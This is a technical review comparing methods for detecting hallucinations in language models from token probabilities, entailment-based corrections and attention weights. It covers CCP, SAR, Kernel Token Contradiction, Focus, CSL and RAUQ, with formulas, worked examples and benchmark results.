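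For the main results, the researchers took labelled responses from various sources, ran each one through Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the probabilities Llama would have given to words it hadn't written. When Llama wrote its own answers, the results were uneven. On the reading-comprehension questions of SQuAD, HALT had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.65 for a version of SelfCheckGPT. The same version of SelfCheckGPT did better than HALT on conversational questions (0.91 against 0.65) and news summaries (0.68 against 0.59). A detector also needs retraining for each model, since moving one from Llama to Qwen lowered its macro-F1 from 67 to 54. If labels are available, retraining takes only minutes of computation.

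Even after training, a model can be uncertain about its next token for reasons unrelated to facts. Moslonka and colleagues warn that uncertainty over style or sentence structure can cause false alarms, which they saw most often near the start of an answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) attributes the problem in mean token entropy to the equal weight it gives every position, so a choice among several acceptable phrasings raises the score just as doubt about the answer would. First-token confidence avoids this only if the answer begins with the name. If the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the decisive word comes sixth, and the entropy of the first word mostly measures how many ways there are to begin the sentence.

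## The case for correcting token probabilities for meaning

A word can have a low probability because there are several good ways to state the same fact, or because several different facts are plausible. The raw probability can be identical in both cases. Suppose a model writing a biography has reached "Her father was a" and writes "doctor" next. Here are two distributions it might have had for that next word.

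| Next word | Relation to "doctor" | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | the word written | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| physician | same fact | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| teacher | rival fact | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| lawyer | rival fact | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| native | another topic | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| strict | another topic | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The token probability is 0.40 and the margin is 0.10 in both columns. The entropy is also the same, because the columns contain the same numbers in a different order. Yet the first model assigns a probability of 0.70 to the father having been a doctor, and the second only 0.48. No formula that uses only the probabilities at this position can distinguish the two models, so a method that does must also compare the words themselves.

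### Claim-conditioned probability

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty mixed together in a next-word distribution: which claim to make next (for example, a father's profession or his birthplace), how to word it, and what is true. Only uncertainty about what is true should count against the answer. The paper's score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is the probability of the meaning the model expressed, given that it was going to make a claim of that type. Semantic entropy also removes uncertainty about wording, but not about which claim comes next.

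To compute it, the software takes the ten most probable words at a position and puts each one in place of the word the model wrote. It then passes each new version, together with the original, to an entailment model, a small classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the new version entails the original, the two words count as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the new word is a rival answer to the same question. Neutral words belong to some other claim, and the method ignores them. The score is then

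$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} p(x_j^k)}{\sum_{k \in E} p(x_j^k) + \sum_{k \in C} p(x_j^k)},$$

where $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th alternative at position $j$, $E$ is the set with the same meaning (including the word the model wrote), and $C$ is the set of contradictions.

In the first case, "doctor" and "physician" add up to 0.70 and the two rivals to 0.10, so the CCP is 0.70/0.80, or 0.88. In the second case, it is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. Both calculations leave out "native" and "strict". Function words such as "the" get a CCP of 1. The confidence in a whole claim is the product of the CCPs of its other words.

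The sorting is rather crude. A father can be both a doctor and a teacher, so the two words count as competing answers only by convention. The result also depends on the direction of the test, because "surgeon" entails "doctor" but not the reverse. If the language model had written "surgeon", the entailment model should label "doctor" neutral, and the score wouldn't reflect any doubt about whether he was a surgeon or some other kind of doctor.

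The result also depends on how much text the entailment model gets. On biographies by the open model Vicuna 13B, CCP had an AUROC of 0.66 when the entailment model got only the earlier words of the same claim. When it got the whole sentence up to that point, it tended to label everything as entailment, and the AUROC fell to 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.60 from multiplying the claim's token probabilities without correction.

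Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split the texts into claims, and FActScore, an automatic fact-checker that uses Wikipedia, labelled each English claim as supported or not. Across four models, CCP had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product of the token probabilities. CCP also scored higher on Chinese, Arabic and Russian claims, which people had labelled, although the difference was only 0.01 for GPT-4 in Arabic.

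On 100 English claims with human labels, CCP reached 0.78 and FActScore itself, which has access to Wikipedia, reached 0.72. This gap may not show that the model's own probabilities are better than the fact-checker, because only about 30 of the claims were false, so the standard error is roughly 0.05, and FActScore gives only a yes or no, which leaves many pairs of claims tied.

### Weighting tokens by relevance

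Another approach leaves the token probabilities unchanged but weights them differently. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "density of an object" when asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. The word "of" accounts for most of the uncertainty, though whether the answer is right depends on "density". The "attention" in the title has its everyday meaning, and the paper's method, SAR, doesn't use attention weights.

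SAR deletes one token at a time and has a sentence-similarity model compare the question and answer with and without that token. The relevance of a token is one minus the similarity, so it is high if the meaning changes a lot. Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights $\tilde{R}_i$ that sum to one, and the score for a single answer is

$$\text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_{i} \tilde{R}_i \log p_i.$$

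With made-up numbers for the same answer:

| Token | Probability | Relevance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| of | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| an | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| object | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The length-normalised probability, which weights all four tokens equally, is 0.60, and "of" contributes 79% of the total negative log-probability. Using the relevance weights instead raises the average to 0.81.

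TokenSAR needs only one answer, so it is a single-pass signal. SentSAR samples several answers and gives more credit to those that resemble the others. The full SAR method combines the two, so it also needs sampling. Most of the improvement comes from the sampling. Duan and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on two sets of questions, generating five answers to each question. The average AUROC was 0.678 for TokenSAR, 0.727 for SentSAR and 0.724 for the combination. Plain negative log-probability scored 0.675, almost the same as TokenSAR. Weighting tokens by relevance does beat weighting them equally, as length-normalised log-probability does (0.644), but the gain only makes up for what normalising lost.

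The researchers also found that tokens of low relevance account for most of the uncertainty in answers from the model OPT-13B. This partly reflects how many such tokens there are, because most tokens have low relevance and the researchers added up the uncertainty in each band of relevance instead of averaging it.

### What the correction gains and costs

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) ran an independent test of both ideas using *MUCH*, a benchmark of 20,751 claims from short answers that four small open models gave in English, French, Spanish and German. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled every claim using a Wikipedia page, and the researchers kept only the answers where the two models agreed on every claim. The table shows AUROC and the extra computing time as a share of the time the models took to write the answers. SAR was adapted here to use a single answer.

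| Score | AUROC | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.732 | 0.5% |

CCP is the best of the four, but its lead over token entropy is only 0.035, and it more than doubles the computing time. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of 3% to 8%, leaving out the step that splits a text into claims. Different hardware and implementations presumably explain much of the gap. Whatever the overhead, CCP loses some of the appeal of a single-pass signal because it has to run a second model on every candidate word at every position.

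Even the best score is not good enough to rely on. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true claims, CCP catches 48% of the false ones. The methods also did worse outside English, which Dentan and colleagues attribute to the entailment models, which work best in English.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, replaces the second model with word statistics from Wikipedia. In their example, a model gives a price as $1,699 but might equally have written $1,499. The tokens "699" and "499" appear next to the same words, so one can stand in for the other, and the method treats them as conflicting answers. "An" and "the" usually appear next to different words, so the method treats a choice between them as harmless.

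For each pair of candidate tokens, the method compares the few tokens that most often stand directly before or after each one. The compatibility $w_{ij}$ is one minus the share of neighbours that the two have in common. If one candidate is the beginning of the other, $w_{ij}$ is 1, because the model could still complete the longer word at the next step. These values form a matrix $A$. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums and $\Pi$ as the diagonal matrix of the candidates' probabilities, the method computes

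$$\kappa = e^{-\tau (D - A)}, \qquad M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2}\, \kappa\, \Pi^{1/2}}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Pi^{1/2}\, \kappa\, \Pi^{1/2})}, \qquad \text{KTC} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$ and $\tau$ sets how strongly compatible candidates merge. Take ten equally likely candidates. If they all contradict one another, $\kappa$ is the identity matrix and the score is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, which is the ordinary token entropy. If they are all compatible, the score at $\tau = 0.3$ falls to 1.30. The correction therefore reduces the entropy but doesn't remove it.

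True synonyms also appear in the same surroundings, so "doctor" and "physician" could look like rivals. The researchers checked 100 pairs of synonyms and found substantially higher compatibility than among other closely related words. This suggests the shortcut works on average, but it may fail for a particular pair.

They compared the methods on 9,359 human-labeled claims from 16 models. CCP still had the highest AUROC. Kernel Token Contradiction came second, but it added only 5.6% to the computing time without a graphics processor, whereas CCP settings of similar quality added 46% with one. Kernel Token Contradiction also did better when few false alarms are acceptable. At the strictest thresholds, which catch at most a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78% of its flags were correct, compared with 69% of CCP's. The researchers chose its settings on these same claims, but the settings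 kept their balance of accuracy and computing time on 19,884 others.

In one of their checks, the method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.476 when it combined token probabilities with information from Wikipedia. Without the Wikipedia information, it was ordinary token entropy and scored 0.452. With only the Wikipedia information, it scored 0.404. Most of the signal comes from the raw probabilities, and the correction for meaning adds a little.

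### Single names and dates

A claim such as "He was born in Lyon in 1941" can be wrong in one word and right in the rest. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labels errors at the level of words or short phrases, called entities. The researchers started with 157 ChatGPT biographies whose claims already had labels. GPT-4o mapped those labels onto the entities, and the researchers checked and corrected the results by hand. Of the 18,785 entities, 15% were false.

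Seventeen other models then processed the biographies to produce the token probabilities. The results below are for Llama 3 8B. Precision is the share of flagged entities that were false, and recall is the share of false entities that the score flagged. Both are measured at the threshold that best balances them.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
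| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The first three scores flag far too many entities. CCP, with a precision of 0.15 and full recall, did best when it flagged every entity in the text. Yeh and colleagues conclude that scores based on individual token probabilities over-predict errors, and that scores that take context into account do better but remain weak. Focus, the best of them, considers only keywords and carries uncertainty from earlier words over to later ones. Even so, 62% of its flags were false alarms. The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of model, and larger models were mostly no better than smaller ones from the same family.

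This result is less favourable to CCP than the one from *MUCH*, partly because of the set-up. The probabilities came from models that hadn't written the text, so they measure how predictable ChatGPT's words were to those models, not ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Fadeeva and colleagues rejected this set-up for their own tests because it can bias the results. The entities also include prepositions and conjunctions, which are rarely false, so a score that skips them, as Focus does, gains an advantage unrelated to detecting uncertainty.

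Error rates vary with the type of word and its position in the sentence. About 36% of numbers and 31% of proper nouns were in false entities, compared with 12% of prepositions. People's names were wrong less often than other names, probably because the prompt supplied the name of the subject. Errors also become more common towards the end of a sentence, rising from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six. Token probabilities, however, are lowest for the opening words and rise as the sentence goes on. A raw probability score therefore flags correct words at the start and misses errors at the end.

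SAR has a different weakness because it deletes one token at a time. If a text mentions "Santa Cruz", removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" barely changes the meaning, so both words get low weights even if the place is wrong. SAR missed more false names than the other scores did.

### Whole answers

For whole answers, the case for correcting probabilities is weaker. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) compared many scores on question answering, summaries and translation while testing RAUQ, the attention-based method it introduced. CCP had a lower average PRR than plain sequence probability, both on four base models (0.285 against 0.318) and on two instruction-tuned models (0.299 against 0.334). The full SAR method made each answer take about nine times as long, and its mean AUROC on the base models was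 0.673, compared with 0.685 for sequence probability. Seven of the people who devised CCP, including Fadeeva, also worked on this comparison, so a careless implementation is unlikely to explain CCP's lower scores.

A more likely explanation for CCP's weaker results is the nature of the tasks. CCP was built to pick out a doubtful claim in a long text where most of the variation is harmless. A short factual answer offers little choice of wording, so the correction has less to remove, but the entailment model still makes mistakes. In translation, the grader also judges wording, and a model that splits probability between two near-synonyms may be about to output the worse one. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that CCP was furthest behind on translation for both instruction-tuned models.

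## The case for reading uncertainty from attention weights

A score corrected for meaning still relies on each token's probability given the tokens before it, and those tokens may be wrong. Suppose a model writes "She was born in Lyon, on the Rhône, in 1941", with a probability of 0.4 for "Lyon" and 0.98 for "Rhône". The 0.98 is conditional on "Lyon", so it doesn't reflect the chance that she was born somewhere else, in which case the river is probably wrong too. The year doesn't depend on the town. Identifying which later words are affected by the doubt about "Lyon" requires a measure of how much each word depends on earlier ones. Attention weights are a natural candidate because they show how much weight each head gives to each earlier token, and the model computes them anyway.

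The argument applies more strongly to some scores than to others. The token probability of 0.4 lowers the sequence probability however confident the later tokens are, but averaging dilutes it. Flagging false words individually is also unreliable, because "Rhône" has a high probability. Since sequence probability also falls as answers get longer, attention should help most with longer answers.

### Passing doubt along, or reweighting it

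In 2023 Zhang and colleagues turned the argument into a method called Focus. In simplified form, the method adds to each token's own uncertainty a share of the uncertainty of the earlier tokens it attends to. In the example, the negative log-probability is 0.92 for "Lyon" and 0.02 for "Rhône". If 0.7 of the attention from "Rhône" goes to "Lyon", the uncertainty of "Rhône" becomes 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.92, or 0.66. If only 0.1 of the attention from the year goes to "Lyon", the year's uncertainty rises by 0.09.

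The full Focus method also runs a separate proxy model and picks out keywords using an entity recogniser and statistics on word rarity. Yeh and colleagues found Focus the best of five scores at locating false names and dates, and they report that filtering words by type and passing uncertainty along both improved it. For whole answers, the proxy model and keyword selection seem to matter less. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried a simplified Focus that used only attention and token probabilities, and its mean PRR was 0.326, against 0.317 for the original.

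Attention can also determine how much each token counts. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, use the question of what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. An answer might repeat the date and mention Buzz Aldrin, but whether it answers the question depends on the words about landing on the Moon. Their score is

$$\text{CSL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j},$$

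which has the same form as TokenSAR, with attention in place of relevance. To get the weights $a_i$, the software puts the question and the finished answer into a new prompt that asks the model whether the answer is correct. It ignores the verdict and reads how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to each token of the answer. This takes one more pass over the text, but no second answer. A variant, CSL-Next, skips the prompt and uses the attention weights at the point where the answer ends.

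Most heads are useless for this purpose, and Llama 2 13B has 1,600 of them. Lin and colleagues compute the score separately for every head, measure its AUROC on 1,000 questions with graded answers, and average the weights of the ten best heads. The method therefore trains nothing but does need labels. They tested it with three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs:

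| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.886 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.882 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| TokenSAR | 0.882 | 0.720 | 0.730 |
| CSL | 0.901 | 0.728 | 0.761 |
| CSL-Next | 0.899 | 0.730 | 0.755 |

CSL scores 0.01 to 0.03 higher than TokenSAR and doesn't need the separate similarity model that TokenSAR requires. CSL discards the model's own judgment of its answer. That judgment did far worse in the paper's test with a similar prompt, averaging 0.61 across the nine combinations of model and question set.

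Choosing ten heads out of a thousand or more may overfit the labelled questions. Lin and colleagues give two pieces of evidence against this. The weights from CSL and CSL-Next usually correlate strongly, even though the prompts are very different. Heads chosen on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a story, also raised the average AUROC over length-normalised probability on both sets of trivia questions, for all three models. But the gains were only 0.007 to 0.017 and varied a lot with the sample of labelled questions. Without the special prompt, heads chosen on CoQA helped in only three of the six cases.

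### A score from attention alone

Focus and CSL both adjust token probabilities. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, proposed a score that doesn't use those probabilities at all. They start from the observation that a model which states a falsehood often gives the true version when sampled again, so something inside it might differ between the two cases even within a single answer. To find the difference, they write a head's attention weights as a square matrix $A$, with one row for each token and one column for each token it can attend to. No token can attend to a later one, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which are also its eigenvalues. For a text of $m$ tokens,

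$$\frac{1}{m} \log \det A = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log A_{ii}.$$

The Attention Score is the log of the attention matrix's determinant, divided by the number of tokens. The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, so the score depends only on how much each token attends to itself. A three-token text might have diagonal entries of 1, 0.3 and 0.2 (the first is always 1, because the first token has nothing else to attend to), which gives a determinant of 0.06 and a score of −0.94. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a high score as a sign that the model is building coherently on its previous inference, but this is a guess about what the diagonal means, and the determinant doesn't support it.

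The method takes very little compute, with reported speed-ups of up to 45 and 450 times over other detectors. It can also run on text from a closed model by passing the text through an open one. But it performed poorly in later tests. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports AUROCs of roughly 0.5 to 0.67 for it on six sets of questions.

One likely reason is that the average runs over the prompt as well as the answer. With a 300-token prompt and a five-token answer, the score almost entirely measures the prompt. When Vazhentsev and colleagues restricted the average to the answer's tokens, the score's mean PRR on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.069 to 0.101. Using a selected head instead of averaging over heads raised it further, to 0.144.

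### How RAUQ works

That selected head comes from their own method, RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), which began with an observation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait, and the model answered with a falcon. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In one layer, most heads put little attention weight on the preceding token throughout the answer. One head put a lot of weight on it at nearly every token, but that weight dropped sharply at "falcon".

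To see whether this was more than an anecdote, they took the ten best and ten worst answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and averaged the attention to the preceding token over each answer. Certain heads had clearly higher averages for the good answers, but averaging over all heads mostly hid the difference. The two groups also differed a little in attention to the token two places back, and hardly at all beyond that. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025), which trains a detector on labelled claims, also found that one to five preceding tokens were enough.

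Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a model making something up relies more on general expectations about the topic and less on the words just before. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the correlation it is meant to explain.

RAUQ turns the pattern into a score in four steps. It first picks one head in each layer $l$, the one with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the $N$ tokens of the answer:

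$$h_l = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{l,h}_{i,i-1}.$$

This needs no labels, because a head whose weight is usually high has the most room to fall. The software then computes a confidence for each token in turn. The first token's confidence is its probability, $c_l(1) = P(1)$. After that,

$$c_l(i) = \alpha P(i) + (1-\alpha)\, a^{l,h_l}_{i,i-1}\, c_l(i-1),$$

where $P(i)$ is the token probability and $\alpha$ sets the balance between it and the part carried over. The uncertainty for the layer is the mean negative logarithm of these confidences,

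$$u_l = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log c_l(i),$$

and the score for the answer is the highest $u_l$ among the middle third of the layers (10 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B).

For the four main models, $\alpha$ is 0.2. If a token has probability 0.95, its predecessor had a confidence of 0.9 and the attention weight is 0.6, the new confidence is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.622. If the attention weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.262, and the token's contribution to the uncertainty rises from 0.47 to 1.34. Token probability alone would miss this difference because it is 0.95 in both cases.

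### What follows from the formula

The recurrence doesn't quite match the argument about Lyon, in which a token should lose confidence if it depends heavily on a doubtful predecessor but not if it doesn't depend on it. In RAUQ, more attention to the predecessor always raises confidence. If the predecessor's confidence is only 0.2, the token above gets 0.286 with an attention weight of 0.6 and 0.206 with a weight of 0.1, so depending less on the doubtful word lowers its confidence. Doubt does carry forward, since 0.286 is well below 0.622, but attention mainly serves as direct evidence that the model's output is reliable. Focus follows the Lyon argument more closely.

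The formula also makes the score depend on length, despite the averaging. This is easiest to see at $\alpha = 0$, where token probabilities after the first drop out and the confidence becomes a running product of attention weights:

$$c(i) = P(1) \prod_{j=2}^{i} a_{j,j-1}.$$

Each weight is below one, so the confidence shrinks with every token. If all the weights equal $a$, the mean negative logarithm of the confidence is $-\log P(1) - \frac{N-1}{2}\log a$, which grows linearly with the length of the answer, $N$. With $P(1)$ at 0.95 and $a$ at 0.6, the mean is 2.35 for ten tokens and 4.90 for twenty.

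At $\alpha = 0.2$ the growth levels off but doesn't disappear. If every token has a probability of 0.95 and an attention weight of 0.6, a one-token answer scores 0.05, five tokens score 0.59, ten score 0.79 and twenty score 0.90, with a limit of about 1.01. The effect vanishes only at $\alpha = 1$, where RAUQ ranks answers exactly as length-normalised probability does. This follows from the formula, though Vazhentsev and colleagues don't report it as a finding. Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so some of RAUQ's success on short answers could come from length.

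### How well it works

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with 15 other methods on twelve datasets: seven for question answering, three for summarization and two for translation. The main tests used four base models (trained only to continue text) with 7 to 10 billion parameters, and further tests used five more models. The table shows PRR averaged over the four main models. The researchers computed PRR only up to the point where half of a model's answers are rejected, reasoning that few users would discard more.

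| Score | Questions | Summaries | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.384 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.357 |
| Simplified Focus | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.326 |
| Sequence probability | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.318 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.240 |
| Attention Score | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.106 |

RAUQ has the best mean score and adds almost no computation. An answer took 1.17 seconds with it and 1.16 without, an overhead of 0.3%, while the sampling methods added between 425% and 820%. But the next-best method, length-normalised probability, adds just as little computation and doesn't need attention at all. RAUQ leads it by 0.027, and all of that lead comes from questions and translation. Measured by AUROC, the lead is smaller, at 0.716 against 0.710.

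The advantage is smaller still on models trained to follow instructions, which are the ones most people use. For these models, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the token probability in the recurrence with a confidence derived from token entropy and raised $\alpha$ to 0.9. RAUQ then averaged 0.379 across Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, compared with 0.365 for plain mean token entropy.

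At that setting, attention has little influence. In a long answer where every token has the same entropy, raising every attention weight from 0.1 to 0.6 increases the confidence by about 5%. At the base models' setting, with every token equally probable, the same change increases it by 77%. The good result on instruction-tuned models therefore comes mostly from entropy.

The Attention Score was near the bottom on almost every other task, but it was the best method for summaries on both instruction-tuned models, with PRRs of 0.32 and 0.23 against RAUQ's 0.20 and 0.15. It also narrowly beat RAUQ on summaries with the base model Falcon 3 10B. The score covers the prompt, which contains the article or dialogue, so it may reflect how hard the text is to summarise. However, it isn't reliable even for summaries. On XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, it scored 0.04 with Llama 3.1 8B (0.02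 when restricted to the summary's own tokens), while RAUQ and length-normalised probability both scored 0.37.

RAUQ's low scores are also less informative than its high ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues read the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest uncertainty and the 20 with the lowest. They found that 95% of the most uncertain answers were wrong, as were half of the least uncertain ones. Most of the errors in the least uncertain group came from the model repeating a common misconception.

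### Taking the recurrence apart

The ablations on Llama 3.1 8B show roughly where the improvement comes from. Each row changes how the confidence of a token is computed.

| Confidence of token $i$ | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| $P(i)$ alone | 0.370 |
| $\alpha P(i) + (1-\alpha)\,c(i-1)$ | 0.330 |
| $\alpha P(i) + (1-\alpha)\,a_{i,i-1}$ | 0.388 |
| $\alpha P(i) + (1-\alpha)\,a_{i,i-1}\,P(i-1)$ | 0.399 |
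| $\alpha P(i) + (1-\alpha)\,a_{i,i-1}\,c(i-1)$ | 0.413 |

Attention alone improves on plain token probability by 0.018, and the full recurrence adds another 0.025. Carrying confidence forward without attention makes the results worse. These results give some support to the argument that errors carry forward, as long as attention controls how much carries over.

However, the table doesn't isolate the contribution of the attention weights, because removing the weight amounts to setting it to 1, which also changes how quickly earlier confidence fades. A comparison with a fixed factor such as 0.5, which keeps the fading but not the information from attention, would show how much the weights themselves contribute.

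Several choices made little difference. Taking the median over layers instead of the maximum gave 0.412, and using all the layers lowered the score by only 0.003 on six of the datasets. Head selection is also stable. On translation, the same head was selected in more than 90% of cases in most layers, and fixing one head per layer using 100 labelled examples per task changed the mean by 0.001.

More surprisingly, subtracting the head's usual weight lowered the mean to between 0.36 and 0.37, and dividing by it lowered the mean to 0.289. Subtracting should have sharpened the signal if a sudden fall in attention is the sign of an error. A low absolute weight seems to work better than a fall from the normal level, which fits the falcon example less well than one might expect.

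The differences in these tests are small compared with how much RAUQ's own scores vary. What appears to be the same configuration on the same model has a mean PRR of 0.413 in the main comparison, 0.395 in the test of fixed heads and 0.388 in a comparison of probability with entropy. Most of the variation comes from one set of news summaries, CNN/DailyMail, where the scores are 0.45, 0.19 and 0.16 respectively. That set also accounts for more than half of the loss from subtracting the usual weight. A lead of 0.02 or 0.03 in the mean is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

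### Errors that contradict the source

RAUQ uses only the attention between neighbouring tokens of the answer. When a model is supposed to work from a document, attention to the document seems more relevant. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. An extrinsic error is a failure of world knowledge, such as inventing details about an animal that doesn't exist. An intrinsic error contradicts the text the model was given or goes beyond it. If the text says that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but counts as an intrinsic error.

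They kept RAUQ's recurrence but replaced the attention to the preceding token with average attention, either over the $m$ input tokens or over all earlier tokens. Some versions also averaged over heads. For extrinsic errors, they tested six instruction-tuned models on questions from Wikipedia and questions about invented entities. For intrinsic errors, they used passages that lack the answer, contradict known facts or contradict themselves.

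Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic errors but did poorly on intrinsic ones, where the attention averages did better. The results for semantic entropy make sense. A model that lacks a fact tends to produce a different made-up answer each time, so its samples disagree. A misleading passage pushes every sample towards the same wrong answer, so agreement among the samples isn't evidence that they are right. On the self-contradictory passages, with Qwen 2.5 7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 and perplexity 0.50, no better than chance. RAUQ reached 0.709, and the version that averages over the input reached 0.722.

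It is much less clear that attention to the passage explains the 0.722. The attention weights at any position sum to one, so their average over $m$ input tokens can't exceed $1/m$. For a 300-token passage that is 0.003, which all but removes the second term of the recurrence. Every token after the first then has a confidence close to $\alpha P(i)$, and if the first token keeps its full probability, as in RAUQ, the score is approximately

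$$u \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(i) \;-\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\log \alpha.$$

The first part is the logarithm of perplexity, and the second depends only on the length of the answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the second part adds nothing for a one-token answer, 0.80 for two tokens and 1.45 for ten. The approximation fails for tokens whose own probability is tiny. Since perplexity alone was at chance on these passages, the gain may come largely from answer length. Hajji and colleagues found that averaging over the input and averaging over all earlier tokens gave nearly identical results. They attribute this to the low attention values, which is consistent with the length explanation. Comparing answers of equal length would settle whether length accounts for the gain.

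Two features of the experiment also favour the attention methods. Hajji and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on the benchmarks for the two kinds of error, while perplexity and entropy have no setting to tune. For the overall results, they also pooled all the datasets before computing the AUROC, which rewards a score for distinguishing between kinds of question. With Mistral 7B, for example, questions about invented entities scored high, answerable questions about a passage scored low, and unanswerable ones fell in between. The signal was harder to see among the passage questions alone. Even with these advantages, the best averaging variant had a mean AUROC of 0.793 over the six models, compared with 0.789 for the original RAUQ and 0.761 for token entropy.

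### Whether attention explains the output

There are good reasons to doubt that attention shows what a model based its answer on, an idea that gives all of these methods some of their appeal. A token with a large weight can still contribute little. Many models have attention sinks, which *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as tokens that draw a lot of attention from later ones while adding little meaning. Hajji and colleagues cite 2020 work by Abnar and Zuidema, which found that raw attention weights in deeper layers tend to even out and correlate only weakly with other measures of a token's importance. In those layers, the hidden state at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so attention to the position of "Lyon" isn't necessarily attention to the word.

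Even when an attention weight reflects influence, it doesn't show that the influence was good. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can attend to the right passage and misread it, and that low weights can mislead because attention may be spread across many tokens. Lin and colleagues, whose method relies on attention to identify important words, concede that the chosen heads sometimes favour tokens no person would consider important.

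A score can predict errors without explaining them, and prediction is enough for ranking answers. The explanation matters more when someone wants to use the weights to locate the error, or expects the method to work on a new model or task because the explanation sounds right. In one relevant experiment, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights in RAUQ with scores from integrated gradients, a technique that estimates each input's contribution to an output from the output's sensitivity to it. The mean PRR over seven datasets hardly changed, falling from 0.444 to 0.440. Both quantities may capture a real dependence on the preceding token, or the recurrence may work about as well with any factor of roughly the right size.

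## The case for detectors trained on attention maps and hidden states

RAUQ picks one attention head per layer by a fixed rule and combines its weights with token probabilities by a fixed formula. A researcher with labelled answers can instead learn these choices from data. The researcher records the model's attention maps and hidden states while it writes a few thousand answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. People who favour this approach hold that a model's internals contain more information about correctness than its output probabilities do, and that this justifies collecting a modest set of labels.

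Most of the effort goes into training a detector, which happens once, because a trained detector takes little time to run. In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) timed seven trained detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. All but one added 15% or less to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that sample five more answers added 420% to 580%.

A detector trained on attention maps or hidden states uses the model's internals and learns from labelled answers, while a formula such as perplexity does neither. Labels help even without internals, as they did when Moslonka and colleagues fitted weights to output probabilities. So a trained detector's win over an untrained formula is not, by itself, evidence that the internals contain extra information.

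### What to read from an attention map

A single answer can produce tens of millions of attention weights, so these detectors first reduce each head's weights to a few numbers. They differ mainly in which numbers they keep.

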